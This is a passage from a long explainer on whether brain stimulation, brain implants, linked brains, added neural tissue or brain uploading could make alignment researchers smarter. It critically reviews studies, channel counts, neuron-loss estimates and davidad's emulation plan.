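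Chance could account for much of what remains. IQ scores vary from day to day, and comparing two people's gains combines the errors in both their before and after scores. If each of the four tests in a session had a reliability of 0.9, which is good for an IQ test, chance alone would produce an advantage of 6.5 points or more about one time in twelve. A bad night's sleep before one session would affect all four tests and make such a gap more likely. George3d6 reported a p-value of 0.00008, but it is only for whether his own scores rose, which nobody disputes, and not for why they rose.

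He replied that having a control solved these problems, and acknowledged that IQ tests are badly designed for retaking. One control is better than none, but a single housemate cannot show how much untreated people's scores usually vary. A proper trial would randomly assign many people to the treatment or a convincing sham, use different versions of the tests with fixed time limits, and test everyone again months later.

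George3d6 tried to collect more data. He sent instructions to 20 interested people, but none followed them. He later had results from 17 others, but only six of them had done the programme, and one had dropped out. He thought the data looked promising. In a companion post, *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*, he said the variation was "huge" and that most of his tests stopped working at about 3 SDs above average, well below the level the pessimists want to reach.

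### Turning off rationalisation

One of the routes Yudkowsky suggested in his 2023 answer to Mowshowitz was to use stimulation to disable the brain's "rationalization circuitry", meaning whatever leads people to invent reasons for what they already want to believe. This would address the fault that he and Soares blame for false confidence in alignment research, even if it didn't make anyone quicker or improve their memory.

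The idea could work only if rationalisation depends on brain activity that honest reasoning doesn't need. A device would have to be able to reach that activity, and suppressing it would have to improve people's judgement, not just make them less confident or gloomier. Researchers have not identified such a circuit, but a few experiments have studied related questions.

After choosing between two things they like equally, people tend to justify the choice by rating the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2015 Keise Izuma and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, near the top of the head, and people then changed their ratings less. The same region helps people notice mistakes and conflicts. The discomfort that leads someone to explain away a problem may also lead a careful scientist to look for the error, so a device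 that dulled it might remove both reactions.

In a 2012 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people guessed their chances of misfortunes such as robbery, learned the true average rates, and guessed again. They usually changed their guesses more when the news was good, which is a form of wishful thinking. After magnetic stimulation of the left inferior frontal gyrus, they took more account of bad news, and the bias disappeared. But Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the standard method for measuring this bias can produce it as a statistical artefact. The left inferior frontal gyrus includes an area that most people need for speech.

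Neurofeedback can alter confidence more directly. In 2016 Aurelio Cortese and colleagues trained ten people to produce patterns of brain activity associated with high or low confidence. The training raised or lowered their confidence in their judgements about moving dots, but didn't make them more accurate. Making an overconfident researcher less certain this way might help a little, but it would weaken their confidence in good ideas as well as bad ones.

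Rationalisation may not have its own circuit in the brain. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that it comes from an ordinary learning process operating in the wrong place. Someone mauled in lion country should become less inclined to go back. If the brain applied the same rule to perception, it would learn not to see lions, because seeing them is unpleasant. On this hypothesis, people avoid painful conclusions through the same mechanism that teaches them to avoid painful actions, so nobody could simply switch it off. Yudkowsky himself cautioned that rationalisation might be mixed up with useful functions.

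### Obstacles and limits

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, thinks magnetic stimulation and ultrasound might remove obstacles to a person's best thinking but probably would not improve on it. He describes magnetic stimulation as "counting up from negative up to zero". The arithmetic studies are consistent with his view, since the people who gained were mostly those who would otherwise have learned slowly.

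But a researcher who reaches their best thinking one day in ten would get far more done if they reached it five days in ten, even if their best days were no better. The gain would be larger still if anxiety or pride had kept them working for years on an idea they could have abandoned in a month. Some readers made a similar case for meditation in the comments on tsvibt's overview. One said that it improves motivation and helps people break out of the stories they tell themselves. Another asked for examples of three people who had meditated deeply and then changed the world other than by teaching meditation. Commenters named several billionaires in reply, though successful people also credit their success to many other habits. One commenter who thought meditation useful added that many top performers already do it, so it would give them no new advantage.

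The disagreement depends partly on why alignment is hard. If it requires ideas that nobody alive could have, calmer researchers will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that able people keep missing flaws in their own proposals because they want the proposals to work. If that is the problem, a less defensive researcher might succeed where a cleverer one would not. But Salamon's story about Bob suggests that someone can become calmer without becoming more honest with themselves. So a trial of stimulation for researchers would have to measure whether they abandoned bad ideas sooner, not just whether they felt better.

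## Could connecting brains to machines or to each other make people smarter?

An electrode inside the brain can detect a single neuron firing, which devices outside the skull cannot do. This precision has made brain-computer interfaces popular with technology executives who want to raise intelligence. In *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Olson (2026) reported that Elon Musk planned for his company Neuralink to make more implants that year so that people could keep pace with AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until an implant can make them smarter.

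The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to program a computer to turn neural signals into better thinking, as Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, pointed out in his overview. His 2022 essay on prosthetic connectivity considers the possible uses of an implant. It could let people operate a computer without moving, but that wouldn't remove what makes philosophy hard. It could feed text directly into the brain, which he thinks would be much like listening to an audiobook. It could add a compass or infrared vision, but special glasses could do the same without surgery.

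He found one advantage of electrodes over a screen. Thousands of unrelated, changing numbers on a screen look like static, and the eyes have to search for whichever number matters at the moment. An electrode always stimulates the same few neurons, so the brain could learn what each channel means, though someone would still have to choose numbers worth sending.

One way around the problem is to let the computer learn its own program. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes connecting electrodes to an artificial neural network and training the network to predict and write brain activity. In Benson-Tilsen's version, the network predicts what a group of neurons will do up to five seconds later and feeds the prediction back to the brain. But a network trained this way learns to do what the brain was going to do anyway, so a researcher who was about to dismiss a good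 idea might just dismiss it sooner. Training the network to improve thinking would require a signal that rises when thinking improves. The brain presumably has error signals, since it learns, but nobody knows which cells carry them or whether electrodes could read them.

Researchers have made some progress with memory, where a test quickly shows which attempts succeeded. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* describes 47 neurosurgical patients who studied lists of words. When software detected brain activity that predicted a lapse, an electrode stimulated the side of the brain. Recall improved if the electrode was near white matter, the long, insulated nerve fibres that connect distant areas. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded epilepsy patients' brain activity when they remembered something correctly, then stimulated their brains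 with similar patterns. The patients' short-term memory improved by about a third. It would be harder to copy successful thinking in alignment research, because nobody can tell at the time which thoughts will turn out to be right.

A reader who had studied the subject for several years thought Benson-Tilsen's overview was too pessimistic. The reader pointed out that surgeons have mostly put implants in brain areas for movement and sensation, so nobody knows what would happen if a computer simulated extra tissue for the areas used in reasoning. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was doubtful because he had not seen a convincing account of what a computer could do for a philosopher's brain, not because of the results of existing implants.

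### What people do with implants now

Neuralink's device is for people with spinal cord injuries or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. It has about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex. When the user tries to move a hand, software turns the firing of neurons near the electrodes into cursor movements. *Slashdot's 7 People Now Have Neuralink Brain Implant* put the number of recipients at seven in mid-2025. Neuralink reported 12 that September and 21 in January 2026.

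Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Within weeks, most of the threads had slipped out of place and stopped working. Engineers changed the software, and he eventually controlled a cursor better than before. Still, the loss of so many threads is a reason for caution about relying on a million connections for decades.

*Not prosthetics*, a 2026 forum post arguing for far more ambitious devices, gives approximate channel counts for the leading companies:

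| Company | Position of the electrodes | Channels | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads in the cortex | 1,000 | Controlling a computer |
| Synchron | Mesh tube in a blood vessel | 16 | Controlling a computer |
| Paradromics | Fine wires in the cortex | 1,600 | Restoring speech |
| Precision Neuroscience | Thin film on the brain's surface | 4,000 | Mapping the brain; prosthetics |
| Blackrock Neurotech | Rigid spikes in the cortex | 128 | Research on movement and speech |

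American regulators cleared Precision's film for up to 30 days of use in April 2025, and in November 2025 they allowed Paradromics to begin a trial of speech restoration.

Some of the most impressive results have come from university trials with only a few hundred channels. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that 256 electrodes let a man with ALS speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with more than 97% of the words correct. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy.

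For someone who can speak and type, such a device would add very little. Paradromics accepts that people's thought and behaviour produce only about 10 to 50 bits a second, but argues that high-resolution implants are still worthwhile because human experience also includes rich sensation and control of the body. In *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data*, the company adds that bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of electrodes. That is a reason to use more electrodes for a prosthetic arm with a sense of touch, but they wouldn't improve a healthy person's thinking.

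### Linking distant parts of one brain

Benson-Tilsen's answer is to leave the computer out and connect neurons to other neurons. An artificial connection within one brain, which he calls prosthetic connectivity, would work as follows:

1. A surgeon puts recording electrodes in one area and stimulating electrodes in another.
2. A neuron near a recording electrode fires, and the electrode detects it.
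3. A wire or radio signal carries the message to one or more stimulating electrodes.
4. Those electrodes excite the neurons around them.
5. Over time, the brain learns which of the new signals are useful.

Nobody would have to know what the signals meant. He would test the method in animals first, then switch on only a few connections at a time in people, so that any mental harm would appear while it was still small.

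His main evidence that more connections would help is that white matter takes up about half of a human's brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Fast nerve fibres are thick and use a lot of energy, so having more of them must have given some advantage. If the skull had no space for more, thin wires could add further connections.

The comparison with rodents is weaker than it looks. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski showed in 2000 that white matter takes up a growing share of the brain in larger mammals, following much the same curve from shrews to elephants. Bigger brains need more wiring to connect their parts, so the human share may reflect brain size rather than anything specific to intelligence. Long fibres also take up a lot of space, so their volume overstates how many there are.

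Benson-Tilsen himself raises other doubts. Adults may already have all the long-range connections they can use, since a growing brain discards many of them. Electrodes are also crude substitutes for synapses. A synapse can inhibit a neuron as well as excite it, and the receiving cell can send chemical signals back to adjust the connection. An electrode that only passes on pulses provides neither, and the brain may need that feedback to learn.

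New kinds of connection might matter more than extra copies of old ones. He suggests sending signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought, to the visual cortex. This large region finds patterns in images, and might then find patterns in a person's thinking. Or the motor cortex, which helps assemble simple movements into complicated skills, might learn to assemble thoughts similarly. He calls both ideas speculative. For example, the visual cortex might find nothing that the rest of the brain hadn't already found.

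Animal experiments show that an artificial link between two points in a brain can change how it works. In 2006 Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz fitted monkeys with a small device that stimulated one point in the motor cortex whenever a neuron at another point fired. After a day or two, activity at the recording point produced movements more like those of the stimulated point, and the change lasted for more than a week after they switched the device off. In 2013 David Guggenmos and colleagues used a similar link in rats with brain injuries, and the rats largely recovered their ability to reach for food. Neither study tested whether an extra link could make a healthy animal better at solving problems, so that would be a sensible experiment to do next.

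A biological version might avoid wires. According to *Neuroscience News' Neural Hotwire*, researchers have built electrical synapses, called LinCx, that connect chosen types of neuron and can bypass a broken connection. These synapses link cells that touch, so they could strengthen or reroute existing pathways but could not carry a signal across the brain where no fibre already runs.

### How many connections would it take?

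Benson-Tilsen's guess of more than a million connections is over a hundred times what current implants provide. He compares this with the corpus callosum, the bundle of over 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It has about 200,000 times as many fibres as a Neuralink implant has electrodes. A million new connections would add only half a per cent to the number of fibres.

The total may be a misleading standard, because those fibres serve many different areas. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated in 2022 that a typical pair of areas in the same half of the cortex shares only about 6,200 fibres, and a pair in opposite halves about 1,300. The results in Hermes (2025), *Anatomy based estimates indicate cortical stimulation sparsely*, agree with theirs. Ten thousand well-placed electrodes could therefore provide more direct connections between two areas than many pairs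 have naturally. Benson-Tilsen had already suggested that tens of thousands might change how someone thinks if they joined areas that previously had almost no connection. The electrodes would still be less selective than fibres, because each one stimulates whatever cells are near it.

Inserting electrodes also kills neurons. The neuroscientist Markus Meister proposed the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device kills for each one it records. Sumner Norman, a neurotechnology researcher who helped write up a 2023 workshop on neurotechnology for alignment, puts it at about 200 for the Utah array, the rigid device that Blackrock makes. He puts it at about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a thin probe that surgeons have used in only a few people.

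Recording a million neurons with Utah arrays would kill about 200 million neurons, more than 1% of the roughly 16 billion in the cortex. With Neuropixels, the loss would be about 2.5 million, or 0.016%. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen estimated in 1997 that adults lose about 85,000 cortical neurons a day through ageing, so the Neuropixels loss would equal about a month of ordinary loss. By this measure, a million connections might be tolerable with the best electrodes. But the deaths would be concentrated in the areas the surgeon wanted to improve, and each insertion can cause bleeding, inflammation and scars.

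Progress has been slow. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons to a million, which is about 6.6 doublings, would take 49 years. Starting from the 1,000 channels in a current Neuralink device would take 74 years. Norman used the same rate to predict recordings of every neuron in a mouse's brain by 2030 and in a human's by 2104, but those dates don't follow from it. From his starting point of 10,000 neurons, reaching every neuron would take about 98 years for a mouse and 172 for a human.

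The old trend comes mostly from animal experiments by small academic laboratories, and companies with billions of dollars might do better. In June 2025 Neuralink presented a plan for 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. The number would double about every eight months, roughly 11 times as fast as the historical trend. If the company met those targets and kept up the pace, it would reach a million channels in the early 2030s. But a company's plan is weak evidence about when surgeons will be able to implant the device safely.

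### The comparison with language models

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, has argued that tens of thousands of channels might be enough, based on a comparison with large language models. These models process text through a stack of layers. In the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, each layer passes on 16,384 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If that is enough for a model to write essays and computer programs, perhaps a similar number of electrodes would let two brains, or two parts of one brain, exchange useful thoughts.

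Comparing the number of channels leaves out how much each one carries. Each of those numbers takes up 16 bits, and the list passes through 126 layers for every token. At 30 tokens a second, that is about a billion bits a second. A neuron that fires a few times a second might convey about 10 bits a second, so 16,384 of them would carry around 160,000, about 6,000 times less. Engineers can round off a model's numbers heavily with little harm, so the real gap is smaller, but counting channels alone hides most of it. The list also contains everything one layer passes to the next, while the same number of electrodes would pick up about one cortical neuron in a million, chosen largely by where the electrodes ended up.

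Another difference is that a model's layers learn together from the beginning to use their shared list, though networks trained separately can also share information through a narrow link. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image-recognition network to a separately trained language model. They left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple translation between them, and the language model could then describe pictures. But to train the translation, they had to calculate how every small change would affect the language model's output, and nobody can do that for a living brain.

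Nesov's comparison therefore does not show that tens of thousands of channels would be enough, though it gives a reason not to treat a million as a firm requirement. The fibre counts from real brains are better evidence for his conclusion than language models are. Neither comparison can be used to estimate how many IQ points the connections would add.

### Joining two people, or 64

Benson-Tilsen expects a link between two people to need far fewer connections than rewiring one brain, because each person can already think well alone. The link would be faster than speech and might convey hunches people can't put into words.

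So far, human brain-to-brain links have carried very little information. In a 2013 experiment, the computer scientist Rajesh Rao thought about moving his hand to fire a cannon in a video game. Electrodes on his scalp detected the intention, and a magnetic pulse made the hand of a colleague in another building press the key. In 2019, Linxing Jiang and colleagues used similar equipment to connect people in groups of three. Two of them could see a falling block and told the third whether to rotate it. Groups were right about 81% of the time, but each message was a yes or a no. Rao has said that neuroscientists tend to avoid research that looks like enhancement and prefer medical projects, which are politically safer.

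A much closer link occurs naturally in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures that relay signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels. The twins show that two people's brains can share some experience while their personalities stay separate. Nothing suggests that the bridge has made them unusually good at solving problems. However, it does not join the areas most involved in reasoning, and their condition affects their development in other ways.

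*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 post, gives the most detailed plan for connecting researchers' brains. Software would first learn how a person's brain responds to sights and touches from a virtual-reality headset and suit. It would then learn to predict what the person was about to say or write. Next, it would connect two people, who would talk aloud while trying to send their thoughts. The software would use their conversation to correct misunderstandings. According to the post, the direct link would convey more than speech after about four months.

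The post estimates about a 45% chance that telepathy would fail entirely, even with good enough hardware. Signals from another person might feel like hallucinations, so each user would control what they sent and received. The post gives such measures about a 75% chance of preventing immediate psychotic effects. It gives a group of ten linked people a 30% chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", one large enough to end the danger from AI.

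Commenters found a serious weakness in the second stage. A study cited to support it had only identified which of ten short phrases a person was about to say, which is much easier than predicting an arbitrary sentence. The post's author admitted misreading the study but still expected better hardware to solve the problem. That hardware would need about a million times the resolution of the 256-channel implant in another study the author cited.

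In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky proposed something larger, using Neuralink-style implants to join people in clusters of 64. He did not explain in the tweet why he chose 64. A cluster of that size has 2,016 possible pairs. If each person had 10,000 channels and divided them equally among the others, each pair would have about 160 in each direction. With today's 1,000 channels per person, each pair would have about 16 in each direction. The cluster would probably need some members or computers to control which thoughts went to whom.

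The chance that someone has a surgical complication would also rise with the size of the group. If each operation had a 1% chance of a serious complication, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 people had one.

A cluster would have an advantage if its members made different mistakes. When people's errors are independent, averaging 64 judgements makes the typical error eight times smaller. But alignment researchers often share assumptions, and if those caused half the variance in their errors, averaging 64 people would reduce the typical error by only 29%. People can also average their judgements by voting, without surgery, so a physical link would have to add something else, such as letting members combine half-formed ideas. It might also spread one person's confident mistake through the whole group before anyone could object.

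A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, another post about enhancement, doubted that faster communication was the right goal, because they thought human progress was limited more by how fast people think than by how fast they exchange information. This is probably true of two researchers who already talk all day, but less clearly true of an expert trying to pass on ten years of intuition, the case advocates of linked brains find most promising.

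### Adding more brain tissue

Linking a person to neurons grown in a laboratory could in principle provide any amount of extra tissue. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain, a system that connected about 800,000 neurons in a dish to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The neurons received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed, and the rallies gradually became longer. The experiment shows that neurons in a dish can adapt to feedback, but not that they could help anyone reason.

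Laboratory tissue also lacks the ordered layers and columns of a real cortex. Without blood vessels, oxygen cannot reach the middle of a piece more than a few millimetres across. One commenter suggested using the brains of living pigs instead, with some human genes to make their neurons more like ours. Benson-Tilsen objected that this might create animals capable of new kinds of suffering, and that low-quality tissue would be of little use without an enormous number of connections.

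Transplants would put the new neurons inside the skull, where they could grow their own connections. Omer Revah and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can work in newborn rats. They transplanted small pieces of laboratory-grown human cortex, which grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers also trained rats to lick for water when light activated the human neurons, which showed that the neurons could influence the animals' behaviour.

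New cells have a much harder time forming useful connections in an adult brain. A few patients with Parkinson's disease have received laboratory-grown neurons, but those cells mainly need to release dopamine in the right region. Neurons for reasoning would need far more specific connections, and wrong connections could do more harm than having too few cells.

The 100 million neurons in Benson-Tilsen's proposal are only about 0.6% of the number in the cortex, and healthy people's totals differ by billions. A transplant of that size would have to go somewhere especially useful to have a noticeable effect. He also suspects that long-range communication in the brain may be the bottleneck in thinking, in which case extra neurons in one place would not help much.

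### Devices without electrodes

Norman agrees that electrodes will not scale to the whole brain. Reaching every neuron would require killing none of them (a butcher number of zero), and he doesn't think electrodes can do that while still recording single cells. But he considers them only the first generation of brain interfaces. Light can measure neurons quickly and precisely, but it doesn't reach far because tissue scatters it. Ultrasound travels much deeper and can resolve details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size contains about 30 neurons, so ultrasound would have to improve to distinguish single cells.

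Ultrasound also usually detects changes in blood flow, which follow brain activity by a second or more. That is fast enough to recognise some intentions. In 2023 Whitney Griggs, Norman and colleagues used ultrasound to work out which of eight directions a monkey planned to move in. But it would be too slow to pass on the signals between neurons, which take thousandths of a second.

Norman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. The company plans to use engineered molecules to make neurons' activity detectable, and ultrasound to carry information through the skull, without putting implants in brain tissue. *Not prosthetics* estimates that its technology is at least ten years away even with much help from AI, and about 30 years without it. Molecules spread slowly and in all directions, so it is hard to see how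 they would convey precise, fast signals.

Science Corporation, founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, is developing a biohybrid chip that sits on the brain and carries living neurons, which can grow into the tissue and form synapses. This could greatly reduce the butcher number, because growing fibres push between cells instead of cutting through them. It would also provide some of the chemical feedback that electrodes lack. In a 2024 preprint, the company's researchers reported that mice could learn to respond when light activated the added neurons. They have not shown that the method improves thinking.

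*Not prosthetics* argues that a device able to communicate with the brain in the brain's own terms would need a few hundred million connections, which would produce a lot of data and heat. The user might need optical cables, external power and a cooling system, and the post argues that regulators probably wouldn't approve a "permanent bundle of cables and pipes exiting patient's head". Norman accepts that the next generation of interfaces may arrive too late if AGI comes soon. He still thinks they are worth developing, because the work mostly uses money and experts that would not otherwise go to alignment. Most of the progress he described had been in reading from neurons. Benson-Tilsen asked him whether any of the new methods could also write to hundreds of thousands of them, since the most promising enhancements need to do both.

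## What would it take to upload a researcher?

Uploading would replace a living brain with software, rather than add something to it as an implant does. According to Benson-Tilsen's overview, which he posted as tsvibt, people could speed up an emulated brain, copy it in the middle of a thought, inspect any part of its internal state, replay the same stretch of thinking exactly, or compare two versions that differ in one small respect. Ten copies of a researcher, each running ten times faster than a living person, would do 100 years of work in a year.

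The copy would also start with ordinary human motives, as enhanced people would, so it might be as fast as an AI system while giving us more reason to trust it.

Running an uploaded researcher faster may not be enough. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue about one plan for uploading people, guessed that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible but wrong answer and kill everyone. Yudkowsky later took a similar view. The commenter still favoured uploading, expecting that people could upgrade an emulated brain as well as speed it up.

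### Copying the causes as well as the behaviour

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical problem in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews developments since then and keeps the roadmap's main distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

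A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for alignment research because a program that sounds like a trustworthy person may not share that person's motives.

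The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop behind it, most participants thought that an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. The roadmap's estimates of the computing power for a human brain in real time rise steeply:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
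| 4 | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

At about level 4, raw computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 such chips. Passing signals between them quickly enough would be harder.

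A commenter on the 2023 dialogue gave a much higher estimate of 1.2 million older chips for a single upload. The commenter started with a large language model's hardware requirements and multiplied them by guesses for the brain's extra synapses, its continuous learning and the slow links between chips. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how much biological detail each includes. Running an upload at ten times the speed of a living brain would also take at least ten times the processing power, and each signal would have a tenth of the time to arrive.

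### From a brain to a program

An upload of a particular researcher would involve these steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain at or just after death.
2. They image it finely enough to see individual synapses.
3. Software traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Researchers infer how each neuron and each connection behaves.
5. A computer runs the model, with a simulated body or some other source of sensation.
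6. Researchers check the model against the original.

Preservation has advanced furthest. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method that pumps a chemical fixative through the blood vessels and then cools the brain without ice forming. The method won Brain Preservation Foundation prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after judges examined the synapses under electron microscopes and confirmed that the structure had survived. Nobody can yet read a memory from a brain preserved this way.

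The process is fatal, so it's unclear who would agree to it. One commenter on the dialogue expected only "possible fanatics" to volunteer, and pointed out that they would also have to be good enough at research to be worth copying. Others compared volunteers to test pilots and mountaineers, or suggested people who were already dying.

Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce at least a zettabyte of data, which is a billion terabytes. The largest human sample imaged at a similar resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

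Tracing has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Newer AI software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors. If its results on small samples hold for a whole brain, most of the correction cost will disappear.

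The fourth step is the least developed. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, and a connection's shape does not fully determine its effect. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

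Recording a brain in action would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon do so in a mammal. They propose to learn the relationship between structure and behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply it to scans of larger brains. This works only if the relationship is much the same in a human cortex. Researchers could test that in mice and small pieces of human tissue, but not in the whole brain they wanted to copy.

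### davidad's plan

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, gave a ten-minute talk in 2023 on a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040 if it had unlimited funding. In the LessWrong dialogue he discussed it with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. He began with an argument about which parts of the brain an emulation can ignore:

1. People can react to things in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster.
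2. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only a very short distance, such as across the gap at a synapse.
3. All other fast signals must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, and brain tissue can maintain one only across a membrane.
5. Fast thinking therefore depends on what happens at membranes and synapses.

If this is right, an emulation can leave out many complicated things inside the cell, including the chemical marks on its DNA. But davidad warned against concluding that a wiring diagram is enough. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical messages into electrical ones, start and stop each pulse, and release the next chemical message. He thought these proteins came in at least dozens of importantly different kinds, so two synapses of the same shape could behave differently. Uploading someone would require knowing how much of each protein every stretch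 of membrane contained.

He was about 70% confident that these proteins would block the plan, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain cells that surround and support neurons, would block it. Thiergart noted that glia can change how fast a neuron conducts signals and how its synapses adapt, so a model might have to include them.

The choice of microscope depends on which proteins need to be identified. Expansion microscopy embeds the tissue in a gel that swells in water, spreading tiny structures far enough apart to distinguish with an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins. Dozens of proteins would need more colours than the labels can provide, so technicians would have to repeatedly wash out one set of labels and add another, or give each protein its own combination of colours. davidad was unsure whether the chemistry would work.

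A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The X-rays pass through thick tissue, so imaging is much faster, but they can distinguish only a few labels. They can also damage the sample, though davidad had become less worried about the damage.

Imaging a brain would cost far less with X-rays than with light microscopes. Expanding a 1.4-litre brain 11 times in every direction multiplies its volume by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. davidad calculated that imaging it would take 190 trillion seconds of light-microscope time. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. With X-rays, he needed about 300 synchrotron beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. That assumes X-ray imaging becomes ten times faster; at his starting speed, the cost would be at least $30 billion. None of these figures includes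 research or staff.

The cheaper route would work if a synapse's shape and size predicted its proteins. Researchers could use expansion microscopy on samples from every brain area to learn the relationship, then X-ray the rest. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has similarly suggested that the brain has a few hundred types of cell and that a cell's shape reveals its type. davidad thought this unlikely, because he believed that people store many memories in the relative numbers of receptor proteins at their synapses.

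Thiergart proposed testing on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it was alive, scan it, build a model from the scan alone and see whether the model produced the same activity. They could repeat this quickly and cheaply. But an organoid has no skills or memories to check, and he suspected that some important processes occur only in a whole brain.

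Another participant worried more about the research process than about any one technique. When a model's results didn't match an experiment, the fault could lie in the experiment, the scan, the program or some part of biology that nobody had thought to include. With so many adjustable parameters, researchers might tune a wrong model until it matched the experiments.

### An upload that cannot learn

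The argument from reaction times applies only to fast thinking, so it doesn't answer Benson-Tilsen's complaint about emulation, that nobody understands the slower processes in neurons. People solve research problems over weeks and months, and their brains change as they do so.

davidad agreed that an upload made by any method he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He had compared it to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form most kinds of lasting memory after brain surgery in 1953.

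Such an upload might still be useful for short tasks. Someone in the discussion guessed that a copy of a mathematics prodigy, made just before an exam, would do almost as well as the original. A commenter replied that the prodigy had done most of the real learning in the months before. Similarly, a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build on its own new ideas would know a great deal of string theory but would not write groundbreaking papers. The commenter added that GPT-4 could already combine stored knowledge quickly. AI systems have improved a lot since then, and some reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a copy limited to quick answers would now add even less.

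davidad's best hope for uploads of this kind was factored cognition, the idea that people can divide a hard problem into many small ones and solve each without remembering the rest. An upload could restart for every piece and leave written notes for the next copy. He did not know whether this works for the hardest problems, and he reported that Yudkowsky considered uploads that cannot learn useless for reducing the risk from AI. Even an upload with full learning would not, in davidad's opinion, save the world, which was partly why he had stopped working on the subject.

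Adding learning to the model would require more biology than a wiring diagram, which would miss changes inside individual neurons. When a worm learns to prefer a different temperature, some of the change happens inside a single neuron, which makes new proteins over several hours. Something similar may occur in mammals. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found evidence that individual cells in the cerebellum of ferrets can learn how long to wait before responding, apparently without a network of other cells to keep time.

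In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, doubts Bostrom's expectation that emulation would need no theory of intelligence. He argues that biology is full of odd mechanisms that a survey of standard cell properties would miss. Researchers who know what a circuit is for can notice that a piece is missing and guess what to look for, while those who are only copying parts have to measure everything. Copying may still be possible, but his argument suggests that progress depends on advances in basic neuroscience, which money can't speed up as reliably as it can build microscopes.

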